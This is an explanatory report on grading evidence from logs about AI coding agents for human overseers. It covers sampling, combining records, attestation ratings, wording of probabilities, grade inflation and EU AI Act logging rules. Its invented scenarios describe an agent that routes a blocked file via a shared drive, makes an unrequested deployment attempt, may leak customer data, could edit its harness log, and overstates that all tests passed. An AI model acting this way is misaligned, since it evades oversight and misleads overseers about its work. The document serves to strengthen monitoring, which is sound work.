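The starting level is not obvious because there is no treatment and no comparison group. Guyatt and colleagues' paper on bias describes a similar case, in which researchers followed more than 97,000 people after a colonoscopy and counted 0.85 bowel perforations per 1,000. Because perforations almost never happen by themselves, the study provides high-certainty evidence without a control group. *Prediction modelling studies for medical usage rates in mass gatherings* also started its evidence at high because its question was not about cause. A random sample of the agent's real tasks can start at high for the same reason.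 The claim "it tests more since we changed its instructions" is causal, so a simple comparison of March with April would start at low, because the tasks may have changed too.

The overseer draws 300 of April's tasks at random. The harness log records a check after the last edit in 264 of them (88%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 84% to 91%). If the log is accurate, the claim is well supported.

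#### Biased logging

For 100 of the 300 tasks, also chosen at random, the overseer has a process log written outside the harness. The harness log shows checks in 88 of these tasks, but the process log shows that a test program ran in only 83. In the other five, the harness logged a test command that never started.

Core GRADE's rule for good and bad trials fits well here. Since the two sources disagree and the better one covers a fair number of tasks, the overseer should use the 83% and keep the grade unchanged. Without a process log, the overseer would have to keep the 88% and lower the grade by one level.

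The direction of the error also matters. If the harness had missed some checks instead of inventing them, the true rate would be higher than 88%, and there would be no reason to rate the evidence down. Guyatt and colleagues describe unblinded malaria trials in which doctors would, if anything, have blamed too many symptoms on the extra drug. The patients who took it still had no more side effects than the others, so the lack of blinding strengthened that conclusion.

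Someone also has to decide what counts as a check, and two reviewers can appear to agree more than they do. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, works through a case in which two graders both pass 85 items, both fail 5, and split on the other 10. They agree on 90%. But since each passes 90% of the items, they would agree on 82% by chance, and their kappa is

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

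An agent that usually tests its edits will produce data skewed toward one label, so a report of "90% agreement" between reviewers should also give the kappa.

#### Small samples

The better records cover only 100 tasks. With checks in 83 of them, the confidence interval runs from about 75% to 89%, which includes rates below the 80% threshold. The overseer therefore lowers the grade one level, to moderate. If the rate stayed at 83%, the overseer would need about 700 tasks to bring the whole interval above 80%.

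An overseer who went back to the harness log would get a narrower interval from its 300 tasks, but it would be centred on the wrong figure because the log overcounts. More data from the log would only make that figure look more precise.

#### Conflicting results

The 100 tasks come from two teams. The agent ran a check in 57 of team A's 60 tasks (95%) and in 26 of team B's 40 (65%). If nobody knows why the rates differ, a manager can't predict what the agent will do for a third team, and the overseer should lower the rating another level, to low.

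If someone can explain the difference, it is better to split the claim. Reviewers do this for surgery on the neck arteries. The operation helps patients who have symptoms and severely narrowed arteries but appears to harm those with mild narrowing and no symptoms, so Schünemann and colleagues recommend a separate table for each group. Suppose team B's projects turn out to have no test suites. The claim is then true for team A (interval about 86% to 98%) and false for team B (about 50% to 78%), both with high certainty. However, the overseer found this split after seeing the results and should confirm it on May's tasks before relying on it.

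#### Test conditions unlike deployment

April's sample came from the firm's own work, so its grade needs no reduction for indirectness. Suppose instead that the only evidence was the vendor's benchmark, in which the agent ran a check in 480 of 500 tasks (96%). The interval would be narrow and far above 80%, but the result would be weak evidence about team B if every benchmark task came with a ready-made test suite and a prompt that mentioned it. In that case, the overseer should lower the grade by one level, or by two if the prompt told the agent to run the tests.

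The measured outcome can also differ from the one people care about. Running a check is a stand-in for producing code that works, and stand-ins can be poor. In one set of 1,750 agent runs that Jarmak describes, one model submitted work in every trial, but an external check found it had solved the task in only 44% of them. Evidence that an agent runs tests is direct evidence for a claim about its testing, but only indirect evidence that its code is reliable.

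#### Selective reporting

Guyatt and colleagues describe how selective reporting distorted the evidence on antidepressants. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had records of 74 trials and judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 negative or questionable trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A doctor reading the journals would have found 48 apparently positive trials out of 51, or 94%, but the FDA had judged only 51% of the 74 trials positive.

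An operator could do the same with audits. If the agent's real rate is 78%, and the operator draws ten samples of 100 tasks and reports only the best one, that sample will typically show about 84%, even though nothing in the report is false. In the April example, the overseer drew the sample, fixed the list of tasks before looking at them and reported all of them, so there is no reason to rate the evidence down. If the operator had supplied the sample, the overseer should have asked how many others there were.

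The complete grading looks like this:

| Step | Evidence | Change | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Random sample of real tasks | | High |
| Biased logging | The second writer's count replaces the harness's | None | High |
| Small sample | The interval, 75% to 89%, crosses 80% | Down one | Moderate |
| Conflicting results | The teams differ, 95% against 65%, and nobody knows why | Down one | Low |
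| Test conditions | The tasks are the firm's own | None | Low |
| Selective reporting | The overseer chose the sample and reported all of it | None | Low |

In Core GRADE's language, the agent "may" test its edits in at least 80% of tasks. The reasons for the grade should appear beside it, because one calls for a larger sample and the other for a conversation with team B. GRADE's reasons for rating evidence up don't help here, since they are mostly ways of ruling out confounding in a comparison.

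Real figures can get lower ratings. In Khan and Kumar K S's 45 coding sessions, the corrected share of editing episodes that ended with a check was 76.6%, with an interval from 64.3% to 82.9%. Because the estimate is below the 80% threshold, an overseer would instead rate the certainty that the agent checks its work in less than 80% of episodes. That certainty drops one level because the interval crosses 80%, and another because one of the researchers judged samples of their own sessions. Anyone applying the result to other developers should lower it one more level, because all the sessions came from one workstation. The certainty is then very low, even though the study was unusually open about its errors.

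### Why the method doesn't suit single events

Core GRADE is meant for paired comparisons of treatments, and with some adjustment it can handle a rate. It doesn't work for a claim about a single event, such as "the agent emailed the contract to the lawyer at 10:02". A single email has no average or confidence interval, and there are no separate studies of it to be inconsistent. Someone who applied the five questions anyway would probably rate the evidence down because it rests on one observation. But one entry in a reliable gateway's log can show whether the claim is true, and 300 other emails would add nothing.

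We can also learn little about a particular case from a good grade for a tendency. A trial can establish that a drug prevents strokes without showing that it prevented one in any given patient. Likewise, if the agent tests 95% of its edits for team A and the log for one task is missing, the overseer can infer that the agent probably tested its work on that task too. But this assumes the task was ordinary. If the log is missing because the run crashed, the agent may have stopped before testing, so the 95% figure doesn't apply.

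## Combining several records into one grade

When no single record settles a claim, a monitoring tool may have to base one grade on several weaker records, some of which agree.

### Whether the classes form one ranking

Giving each claim the grade of its highest-ranking record would be simple, but it is easy to construct cases where this gives the wrong grade. The method would rank controlled facts first, then signed, observed and inferred ones.

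Suppose an operator signs a harness log that lists no external email on 4 March. Another firm's mail gateway has an unsigned log showing that the agent's account sent customers.csv to a newspaper that morning. Ranking signed facts above observed ones would put the harness log first. But a signature can't show that a log is complete, so if the gateway is reliable, its unsigned entry is much better evidence. The reverse ranking wouldn't work either, because a mail provider's signed receipt is better evidence of delivery than an unsigned line in the harness log.

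Now suppose the overseer's own gateway blocks the email, which makes the block a controlled fact. The agent then copies the file to a shared drive, and the drive's log records a download from outside the firm. Both records are accurate, but the gateway's record covers only one message, not everything that happened to the file. If a tool graded the claim "the file stayed inside the firm" by its highest-ranking record, it would label a false claim as controlled.

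A grade must therefore describe how well a record supports a particular claim. Soei's ranking partly reflects this, since it puts an agent's report above an observation for claims about intent but below one for claims about the world. "Unknown" doesn't belong in a ranking of records, because it describes a claim that the records can't settle.

Once the tool has specified the claim, it can check how the records relate to it. If each record supports the whole claim, they may corroborate each other. If each supports a different part, the claim depends on all of them, and each additional part is another way the claim could be false.

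### Two logs that agree

Khan and Kumar K S propose a formula for merging independent signals that support the same conclusion:

c = 1 − (1 − w₁c₁)(1 − w₂c₂)…

Here cᵢ is the confidence from signal i, and wᵢ is a weight for the signal's reliability. The product wᵢcᵢ is the weighted confidence, and 1 − wᵢcᵢ is the doubt that remains. The formula multiplies these doubts together and subtracts the result from 1.

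Suppose two logs both show that the agent's email reached the firm's lawyer, each with a confidence of 0.8 and a weight of 0.9. Each log has a strength of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and leaves a doubt of 0.28, so together they give

1 − 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.92

If the second log is a copy of the first, the answer should stay at 0.72, because the copy would contain the same entry whether or not that entry was true. The formula doesn't distinguish copies from independent records, so it would return 0.998 for five copies of one log. Similarly, the Iraqi informant Curveball's claims seemed better supported each time a briefing repeated them.

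In Soei's design, the system abstains when its highest score is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it would correctly abstain if it counted a log and its copy as one record, but would accept the claim if it counted them as two.

Khan and Kumar K S state that the signals must be independent, so counting copies would misuse the formula. Partial overlap is harder to avoid. For example, Soei's design uses file paths and the history of which files change together to work out which part of a project an agent was working on, but files in the same folder often change together. None of the six questions in the pilot study tests the formula, so nobody knows how much such overlap would inflate its scores.

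Two records can also share an origin without either being a copy of the other. In one of the *Hearsay* tests, the harness falsified a test result before it reached the log or the model, so the log and the separate record of model traffic agreed on a false result. Abak gives a useful minimum test for independence: a corroborating record is not independent if the party making the claim can rewrite it.

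### The same logs with likelihood ratios

Bayesian updating starts from a prior, the probability of the claim before anyone looks at the logs, and revises it using each log's error rates. The likelihood ratio of a log entry is how many times more often the entry appears when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose each log shows a delivery for 90% of emails that arrived and for 35% of those that didn't. A delivery entry then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.35, or about 2.57.

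With a prior of 50%, the odds start at 1 to 1, and each independent log multiplies them by 2.57:

after one log: 1 × 2.57 = 2.57, or 72%

after two logs: 1 × 2.57 × 2.57 = 6.61, or 87%

So one log still gives 72%, but two give 87% instead of 92%. If the second log is a copy, its likelihood ratio is 1 once the first log is known, and the probability stays at 72%. If the second log copies half its entries from the first and records the rest directly, the probability is about 78%, so copying half the entries removes more than half the benefit of a second log.

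The gap between 87% and 92% comes from the prior. The table keeps the result after one log at 72% and changes the prior:

| Prior | Likelihood ratio of each log | After one log | After two independent logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.1 | 72% | 98% |
| 36% | 4.57 | 72% | 92% |
| 50% | 2.57 | 72% | 87% |

If the claim was unlikely to begin with, a log that raised its probability to 72% must be strong evidence, and a second log of the same quality raises it much further. Soei's formula doesn't include a prior, and for these logs it matches the Bayesian answer only if the prior is 36%.

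The formula also treats every signal as support for the claim. Suppose two independent records would each, on its own, lower the probability of a claim from 50% to 30%. Bayesian updating combines them to give 16%, but entering 30% for each into the formula gives 51%. Soei's design handles contrary evidence by scoring competing explanations and scaling the scores against each other. This works only if someone has listed the right competing explanation.

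Bayesian updating needs error rates and a prior, and a firm often has neither. It can measure the error rates by planting known events, and it can report the result for several priors if people disagree about which to use. Even with rough figures, a firm can see how much the quality of a record matters. The more accurate gateway in the newspaper example had a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.00001, or 99,000. Matching it would take 13 independent logs with a ratio of 2.57 each.

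### A claim that needs five links

Now take the claim "the agent sent customers.csv to a journalist without approval". It is true only if all of these are true:

1. The email left the agent's account.
2. The agent sent it, and not a person using the same account.
3. The attachment was customers.csv.
4. The address belongs to a journalist.
5. Nobody had approved the email.

If each link has a probability of 0.95 and they are independent, the probability of the whole claim is

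0.95⁵ = 0.77

On ODNI's scale, a claim that depends on five links, each at least "very likely", is itself only "likely". A report that shows five green ticks can easily hide this. With 14 such links, the claim would be more likely false than true.

Independence matters here too, but a wrong assumption about it causes a smaller error. The chance that at least one of the five links is false can't exceed 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, so the claim is at least 75% likely to be true however the links are related. It can't be more likely than any one link, which is 95%, and it would reach that figure if all five links came from a single log that was either completely right or completely wrong. A shared origin therefore makes a chain more likely to hold, although it makes corroboration weaker.

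The calculation also shows where more evidence would help most. If gaps in the approval log lower the probability that nobody approved the email to 0.6, the probability of the whole claim falls to 0.49. Raising one of the other links from 0.95 to 0.99 would increase it only to 0.51, while filling the gaps could bring it back to 0.77.

If the approval log is missing and nobody can estimate that link, the tool can use the first four links to report a probability of 0.81 that the agent sent customers.csv to a journalist, and report the approval as unknown. It should not insert 0.5 for the missing link. If the records contradict any one link, for example by showing that the address belongs to the firm's lawyer, they contradict the whole claim, even with the approval log missing.

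### The weakest-link rule

People often have only grades for the links, such as "high" and "moderate", rather than probabilities. A common rule is then to give the claim the grade of its weakest link. *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr, Dodson and colleagues, 2013) applies this rule to the systems that US federal agencies use to check who is logging in. It uses four levels of assurance from the White House Office of Management and Budget, and bases a system's overall level on the "low watermark", the lowest level among its components. The reason is that an attacker will probably target the weakest component, such as a password or key that meets only Level 2 when everything else meets Level 3.

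This reasoning also applies to a monitoring tool when someone can choose which record to falsify. An agent trying to hide an email would be more likely to edit the harness log than to forge the mail provider's signature. If a claim depends on both records, a strong signature gives little protection against a false log.

When errors are accidental, the rule rates long chains too highly. It would give the claim about the journalist a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.77, and adding another ten links at 0.95 would not change the result. GRADE avoids this mistake by lowering the rating for each additional serious problem.

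Taking the lowest grade is too strict when it includes records the claim doesn't need. If a reliable gateway logged that a contract was sent and an unreliable agent also reported sending it, taking the lower of the two grades would let an operator improve the result by deleting the agent's message. The tool should apply the rule only to links that the claim requires. It can also remove a weak link by leaving out a detail nobody needs, such as by reporting that an email left "on 4 March" if the clock is too unreliable to support "at 10:02".

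Under Abak's more careful requirement, combining evidence "MUST NOT strengthen the weakest input beyond its verified meaning", so a strong record can support a claim without making a weaker record more reliable.

### One score or several ratings

Someone on duty with 400 alerts can't read five ratings for each, and needs to know which to open first. Software that cuts off an agent's access automatically needs a single value to compare with a threshold. If the tool doesn't combine the ratings, readers will do so themselves, probably in different ways, as the Army captains did with the Admiralty Code. Developers can also compare a single probability with outcomes and correct it if it's badly calibrated.

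These are good reasons to calculate a score for sorting, but that score should account for the size of the possible loss as well as the strength of the evidence. An alert with a 5% chance of a $50,000 loss has an expected loss of $2,500, and one with a 90% chance of a $1,000 loss has an expected loss of $900. The first alert should usually rank higher, even though the evidence for the second is much stronger.

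The case for several ratings is that the same score can call for different actions. Soei's design includes a score for how far to trust that a task is complete:

trust = coverage × e^(−δ × age) × (1 − f)

Coverage is the share of the task's files that a check used, the middle term shrinks as the evidence gets older, and f is a penalty. Suppose f is zero for two tasks. A fresh check covered half of the first task's files, so that task scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An older check covered all of the second task's files, but its middle term has fallen to 0.5, so that task also scores 0.5. The developer should check the remaining files in the first task and rerun the old check in the second, but can't tell this from the scores. Khan and Kumar K S make the score secondary to the labels "verified", "unverified" and "contested", but these labels don't separate the two tasks either.

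Abak also gives separate results for the records and for the claim someone wants to make. The records get a result such as "pass" or "fail" for whether they add up, and the claim is rated as fully supported, conditionally supported or not supported by the evidence. For example, a stop instruction that every listed gateway has confirmed can pass, while the claim that it covered every route is only conditionally supported. The report must then name the missing condition.

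### How NIST split one level into three

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Grassi, Garcia and Fenton, 2017) replaced NIST's single level of assurance for logins with three. The identity level covers how well a system has established who someone is. The authentication level covers how strongly the person proves control of the login, and the federation level covers how well systems protect the statements they send each other about logins.

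Their example is a government website where people upload résumés. The site stores personal information, so it needs a login with two factors, such as a password and a phone. But the agency doesn't need to know who the user is, since anyone may submit a résumé for someone else and the agency will check identities before hiring. The site should therefore use authentication level 2 and identity level 1.

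Under the 2013 rule, this site would have been at Level 1 overall despite its two-factor login, because every higher level required proof of identity. To get a higher rating, the agency would have had to collect identity information it didn't need, which Grassi and colleagues count as a risk in itself. NIST's *Change Log* gives a similar reason for the split, which is that people may need to log in securely under a pseudonym.

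In July 2025, Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues (2025) replaced these guidelines with a new edition under the same title. It keeps the three levels but partly restores the single number. According to NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, part of the new edition, an agency first combines the possible harms from an intruder into one impact level for each group of users. That level sets the same starting point for identity, authentication and federation. The agency can adjust the levels after considering privacy, ease of use and current threats, and it must document its decisions.

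NIST's levels are requirements for a system, not grades of evidence, so this is only a loose precedent for monitoring. But a monitoring tool can have the same problem if it combines a log's accuracy and coverage into one grade. A very accurate log that misses half of the agent's actions would get a low grade, and the operator might spend money on signatures when the tool needed another sensor.

### Ratings that make no assertion

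Remote attestation is a closer precedent because it does grade evidence. A device sends evidence about its hardware and software to a verifier, which rates that evidence so that other systems can decide whether to trust the device. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines eight ratings, for aspects such as the device's configuration, hardware, files and stored secrets. It is an Internet-Draft from an IETF working group, and its May 2026 version had an expiry date of 19 November.

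Each rating is a number from −128 to 127 that falls into one of four tiers:

| Tier | Meaning | Example for the device's files |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming | The verifier supports this aspect | It found only approved files |
| Warning | The verifier has a concern | It found unrecognised files |
| Contraindicated | The verifier considers this aspect untrustworthy | It found programs that should not be there |
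| None | The verifier makes no assertion | It had too little evidence |

If several ratings could apply to one aspect, the verifier must give the worst. It first checks for a reason to rate the aspect contraindicated, then for a reason to warn, and affirms the aspect only if it finds neither. This weakest-link rule applies within each aspect, so the ratings for the other seven remain visible.

The "none" tier has three codes. A 0 means there was too little evidence, a 1 means the evidence contained something the verifier couldn't evaluate, and a −1 means the verifier malfunctioned. Whoever receives a 0 should treat it as if the verifier had given no rating, so a lack of evidence counts neither for nor against the device. A −1 is a reason to repair the verifier. The draft is inconsistent about whether a device can have no ratings. Its text allows an empty set, to confirm that an appraisal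 took place, but its data format requires at least one rating.

Voit and colleagues also limit the number of ratings and include only distinctions that could change what the recipient does. A monitoring tool could use the same test. If nobody would act differently on learning that a log was "fairly" rather than "usually" reliable, the tool doesn't need both grades.

A companion format adds an overall status, whose stated purpose is to let recipients see the overall result easily. In IETF's *EAR* (2025), this status was mandatory and could be no better than the worst rating. IETF's *EAR* (2026) makes it optional and applies the same limit across the parts of a composite device. It seems right for a monitoring tool, too, to keep separate ratings as the record and add a summary that follows a published rule.

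The rule has to specify how to treat "none". Voit and colleagues number the tiers 0 for none, 2 for affirming, 32 for warning and 96 for contraindicated. Code that finds the worst tier by taking the largest number would rank "none" as better than "affirming". A device with one affirming rating and seven aspects that nobody could assess would then be "affirming" overall. A monitoring tool that made this mistake would give its best summaries to agents that left almost no evidence. It could avoid this by stating in its summary how many areas were not assessed, as in "no problems found in 1 of 8 areas; 7 not assessed".

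## Wording, displaying and checking the grades

Someone reading a monitoring report in the morning may have only a few minutes to decide whether to use an agent's overnight work. The grades help only if dashboards and summaries reproduce them accurately and the reader understands them as the grader intended.

### A report on one night's work

In this invented example, a firm tells a coding agent at 22:00 on 3 November 2026 to fix a rounding error in its invoices. The agent works until 06:00, makes its last edit at 05:20 and reports that all tests pass. The firm's security team is the overseer. It runs the gateway for deployments to the live billing service, and its report has five claims:

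| Claim | Grade | Writer | Period covered | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our gateway refused the agent's request to deploy code to the live billing service at 02:14. | Controlled | The security team's gateway | 22:00–06:00 | A sign that the agent could edit the gateway's rules or log |
| The code host reported, in a signed receipt, that it received version 7f3a from the agent's token at 05:31. | Signed; signature and revocation checked | The code host | This upload only | News that someone had stolen the host's key |
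| The harness log shows 180 of the project's 214 tests passing at 04:52, before the agent's last edit. | Observed | The test program, copied by the harness | The test run at 04:52 | Our own test run, or a process log with a different result |
| The agent's change probably (about 75%) fixes the rounding error. | Inferred | A language model that compared the code with the bug report | Version 7f3a only | Recalculating last month's invoices with the new code |
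| We do not know whether the agent sent customer data outside the firm between 01:10 and 01:50. | Unknown: record lost | Nobody; the network log has a gap | 01:10–01:50 | The cloud provider's traffic log, due at noon |

The 75% comes from the model's record. Developers had checked 40 of its earlier judgements of this kind and confirmed 30 (95% confidence interval 60% to 86%).

The table is ordered by grade, but a manager should see the refused deployment and the missing network log first, because nobody had asked the agent to deploy anything and the missing log could hide the most serious harm. The third claim is the easiest to improve, because the team can run all 214 tests on version 7f3a and replace an observed fact about old code with a controlled fact about the current code.

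Zhao's suggested worksheet for claims about agents has two other useful fields. "Gaps and next steps" would hold the instruction to run the tests. "Out of reach" lists questions that can't be answered from any of the records, including here why the agent tried to deploy.

#### The careless version

A less careful tool might have summarised the same night like this: "Verified: all tests passed. The agent fixed the rounding error and made no unauthorised changes. No data leaked. Signed logs available. Confidence: high."

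| Wording | Error |
|---|---|
| "Verified" | It names no checker. The only evidence is test output that the harness copied. |
| "all tests" | The agent ran 180 of 214. |
| "passed" | They passed on an earlier version, which the agent edited 28 minutes later. |
| "fixed the rounding error" | A model's judgement, wrong about one time in four, appears as an event. |
| "no unauthorised changes" | The gateway refused one request. The summary turns this into a claim about every route and hides the attempt. |
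| "No data leaked" | A 40-minute gap in the log has become evidence that nothing happened. |
| "Signed logs" | The only signature is on the receipt for the upload. |
| "Confidence: high" | One label covers claims with very different support, so the reader can't tell which to doubt. |

Several of these statements could still be true. The fix may work, and the agent may have sent nothing during the gap. A manager could therefore rely on such summaries for months before one caused visible trouble.

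### Words with and without numbers

The fourth claim has a number beside "probably" because readers interpret such words very differently, even when an official definition is available. The best evidence comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments and defines its probability terms in a table.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought the authors intended, with a lowest and a highest plausible value. One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the IPCC's table at any time by clicking a button. The researchers then counted the people whose whole range fell within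 the official one:

| Term | Official meaning | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

This test is strict, since one bound slightly outside the official range was enough to fail it. Some sentences were also confusing, such as one in which heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. But readers did worst on the sentences with "very likely", which were mostly straightforward. A definitions page that readers have to open is not enough.

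Printing the numbers in the sentence works better than giving readers a separate table. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger experiment with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Some participants had the IPCC's table, while others saw the range beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Printing the range raised the share of estimates that matched the official meaning from 19% to 37% for "very likely" and from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely". Across all the terms, the share rose from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*.

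So most readers still gave an estimate outside the range printed in front of them. Some may have given their own opinion about the climate instead of what the sentence meant. Whatever the reason, designers of a monitoring tool can't assume that adding a number fixes the problem, and they should test the tool's sentences on the people who will use it.

Budescu also recommends changing the definitions to fit ordinary usage. Definitions based on how Americans use the four terms matched about 40% of the readings by British and Australian participants, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Part of this gain probably comes from wider bands at the extremes, which are easier to match but less informative. Wider bands would be a poor choice for a tool whose users act on small probabilities. If cutting off an agent's access is worthwhile whenever the chance of a leak is above 1%, "very unlikely" could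 describe a case on either side of the threshold, and the manager would need a number to know which side it is on.

The European Food Safety Authority decided against using words alone. Its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* found that all the research it reviewed criticised the practice. *Verbal probabilities* notes that many people consider words better at conveying vagueness and less likely to suggest false precision. But a numerical range can also convey vagueness, and Budescu suggests letting authors narrow the standard range when they know more, as in "likely (65%–75%)".

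Wording can also change how readers react to the same probability. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, explains that "it is possible" draws attention to an event happening, while "it is doubtful" draws attention to it not happening. A tool could describe a 20% chance of a leak as "possible" or "doubtful", and "possible" would probably worry a manager more. The tool should fix its wording for each probability range in advance and always frame a claim in the same direction, for example as the chance that data left the firm.

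These experiments tested how members of the public read sentences about the climate, not what engineers do after an alert. But professional experience may not help much, because the intelligence analysts in Irwin and Mandel's experiments also gave incoherent numbers for "likely" and "unlikely".

#### Making a grade easy to check

A reader who understands a grade may still not act on it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* cites 2021 research by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that people may accept an AI recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it. In the worked report, a manager who doubts the test result should be able to open the 04:52 entry with one click. If the manager has to search a log of several thousand lines to find the entry, they will probably accept the claim whatever its grade.

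Adding more warnings and approval requests could weaken oversight, since people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. The paper recommends saving interruptions for actions that are hard to reverse, are highly uncertain or affect other people. The security team could therefore send an alert about the missing network log immediately and leave the upload receipt for anyone who wants to look it up.

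Symbols need the same caution as words, since a green tick could mislead people just as the browser padlock did.

### Why grades inflate

A tool may start with careful grades and still end up with careless ones if the people who use it gain from higher grades.

#### Operators who grade their own agents

Suppose a vendor earns a bonus for every task its agent completes with the grade "verified". Many cases will be borderline, such as a task where a test covered only half of the changed files. If the vendor grades these cases itself, it has a reason to choose the higher grade each time, and it can do so without lying.

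*When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that an agent that takes an action may also write the explanation, the validation and the statement of confidence that justify it. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

The operator should supply the records, and someone else, who gains nothing from the result, should assign the grades under a published rule. Where possible, the grader should get the records directly from their writers. Software can recompute some grades from the evidence, as Mih's verifier does, but a person needs to judge borderline cases.

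A firm that can't afford to have an outsider grade everything can have one regrade a random sample without seeing the original grades. Say the two graders disagree on 14 of 50 claims, and the operator's grade is the higher one in 12 of them. If the disagreements were random, each side would be higher about half the time, and the chance of a split at least this favourable to the operator would be

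(91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 106 / 16,384 ≈ 0.6%

The numerator is the number of ways to get 12, 13 or 14 of the 14. The firm could then be fairly sure that the operator grades more generously, but would still have to work out which grader is right.

#### Summaries that drop qualifiers

The security team's third claim could change as it moves up the firm:

1. Monitoring report: "The harness log shows 180 of the project's 214 tests passing at 04:52, before the agent's last edit."
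2. Dashboard: "180 tests passed."
3. Weekly email: "Tests passed."
4. Board presentation: "Verified."

Each editor removed only a few words, and none invented anything. The intelligence on Iraq's weapons and the Cochrane review of masks lost qualifiers in much the same way.

Abak treats it as a separate evidence failure when a source records a distinction correctly but downstream software erases it. The draft requires qualifications to appear wherever a result does. It also forbids such software from silently merging different states, such as "deny", "defer" and "timeout", into one that a recipient could take for something stronger. A dashboard with only green and red needs a third colour to show the gap in the network log.

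A board presentation has to be short, so the grader can write a short form of each claim that keeps its qualifiers, such as "180 of 214 tests passed, before the last edit". If the summary is still too long, its writer should drop whole claims instead of qualifiers, and state how many were left out. To check that this works, someone can pick 20 claims from last month's summaries, trace each back to the original report and count how many changed in scope or grade.

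#### Unknowns that cost too much

Suppose an engineer on duty who reports "unknown" has to spend an hour explaining the gap to a manager, while "no leak found" closes the case. A firm could try to deter false reassurance by auditing 10% of such reports and penalising the wrong ones. If 5% of the gaps really do hide a leak, the engineer has a selfish reason to report "unknown" only if the penalty P satisfies

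0.10 × 0.05 × P > 1 hour

so P has to be more than 200 hours of work. No sensible firm would impose such a penalty, and most engineers are more honest than this calculation assumes. But it shows why it is more practical to make "unknown" cheaper to report than to punish people for avoiding it.

The tool can fill in the reason for the gap, and the team responsible for the missing log can explain it. Abak's draft suggests using a safe default, a retry, an escalation or a call to a person in the meantime, depending on the risk. In the worked example, a standing rule could cut off the agent's access to customer data until the traffic log arrives at noon, so nobody has to argue for the cutoff at 6 a.m.

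The deleted-record test that Zhao proposed for auditors would also show whether a firm's graders still use the label.

### Auditing the grades

The most direct check on inflation is to go back later and count how many claims at each grade were true. Suppose the security team's tool issued 3,200 graded claims in a quarter, not counting unknowns. An auditor draws a random sample from each grade and investigates every claim in it. These figures are invented:

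| Grade | Claims | Audited | True | False | Unsettled | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 500 | 50 | 49 | 0 | 1 | 98–100% |
| Signed | 300 | 50 | 47 | 1 | 2 | 94–98% |
| Observed | 2,000 | 100 | 84 | 10 | 6 | 84–90% |
| Inferred, "probably (about 75%)" | 400 | 100 | 52 | 40 | 8 | 52–60% |

The lower figure in the last column counts every unsettled claim as false, and the higher one counts them all as true. Reporting both prevents the auditor from improving the result by setting difficult cases aside.

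The clearest problem is with the inferred claims, for which the tool's 75% is too high. Even if all eight unsettled claims were true, the share that were true would be 60%, with a confidence interval from about 50% to 69%. The original 40 judgements may have been unusually easy, since developers chose which ones to check. The tool should print a lower number until the model improves.

The tool never gave the ten false observed claims a probability, so the auditor should look for a common cause instead. If seven of them were about tests that ran before the agent's last edit, the developers can fix the wording with a single rule.

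A combined score would hide all this. Weighted by the number of claims, it would show that at least 83% of the quarter's claims were true, although only 52% to 60% of the inferred ones were. Zhao found a similar problem when rerunning a benchmark for rules that flag agents with more permissions than they need. One set of rules scored 0.654 out of 1 overall, but its scores on the six data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. On two of the sources, it did slightly worse than a rule that flagged everything.

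The auditor needs better evidence than the grader had. An auditor who only rereads the harness log will confirm nearly every observed claim, including the ones where the log is wrong. The auditor can check test results by rerunning the tests, and emails by asking the recipient's provider.

Claims graded "unknown" need their own count, because the grade can't be scored by whether the claim turned out to be true. For each one, the auditor should check whether the tool already had a record that would have settled the claim. If it did in 15 of 60 cases, the tool is using "unknown" in place of checking its records. The reverse error, a confident grade on a claim that should have been graded "unknown", will appear among the false and unsettled claims in the table.

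Counting true claims will not catch mild inflation. Suppose that in the next quarter the tool moves 200 of the inferred claims up to "observed" without any new evidence. By the lower count, the share of observed claims that are true falls to

(2,000 × 0.84 + 200 × 0.52) / 2,200 = 81%

A drop from 84% to 81% is too small to detect with samples of 100, so the auditor should also check whether each sampled claim met the published rule for its grade. A model's opinion filed under "observed" breaks the rule even if the opinion is correct.

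### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logs and overseers, but they apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The classification depends on what a system is used for. An agent that screens job applicants would probably qualify, while the coding agent in the worked report probably would not.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring both the system's operation and the product after its release. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match and who verified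 the result.

The European Commission's *Article 14* covers human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
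- intervene, or stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Both articles were due to apply earlier, but missing technical standards led to a delay. An amending law that the European Union adopted on 8 July 2026 set the dates now in force:

| High-risk system | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
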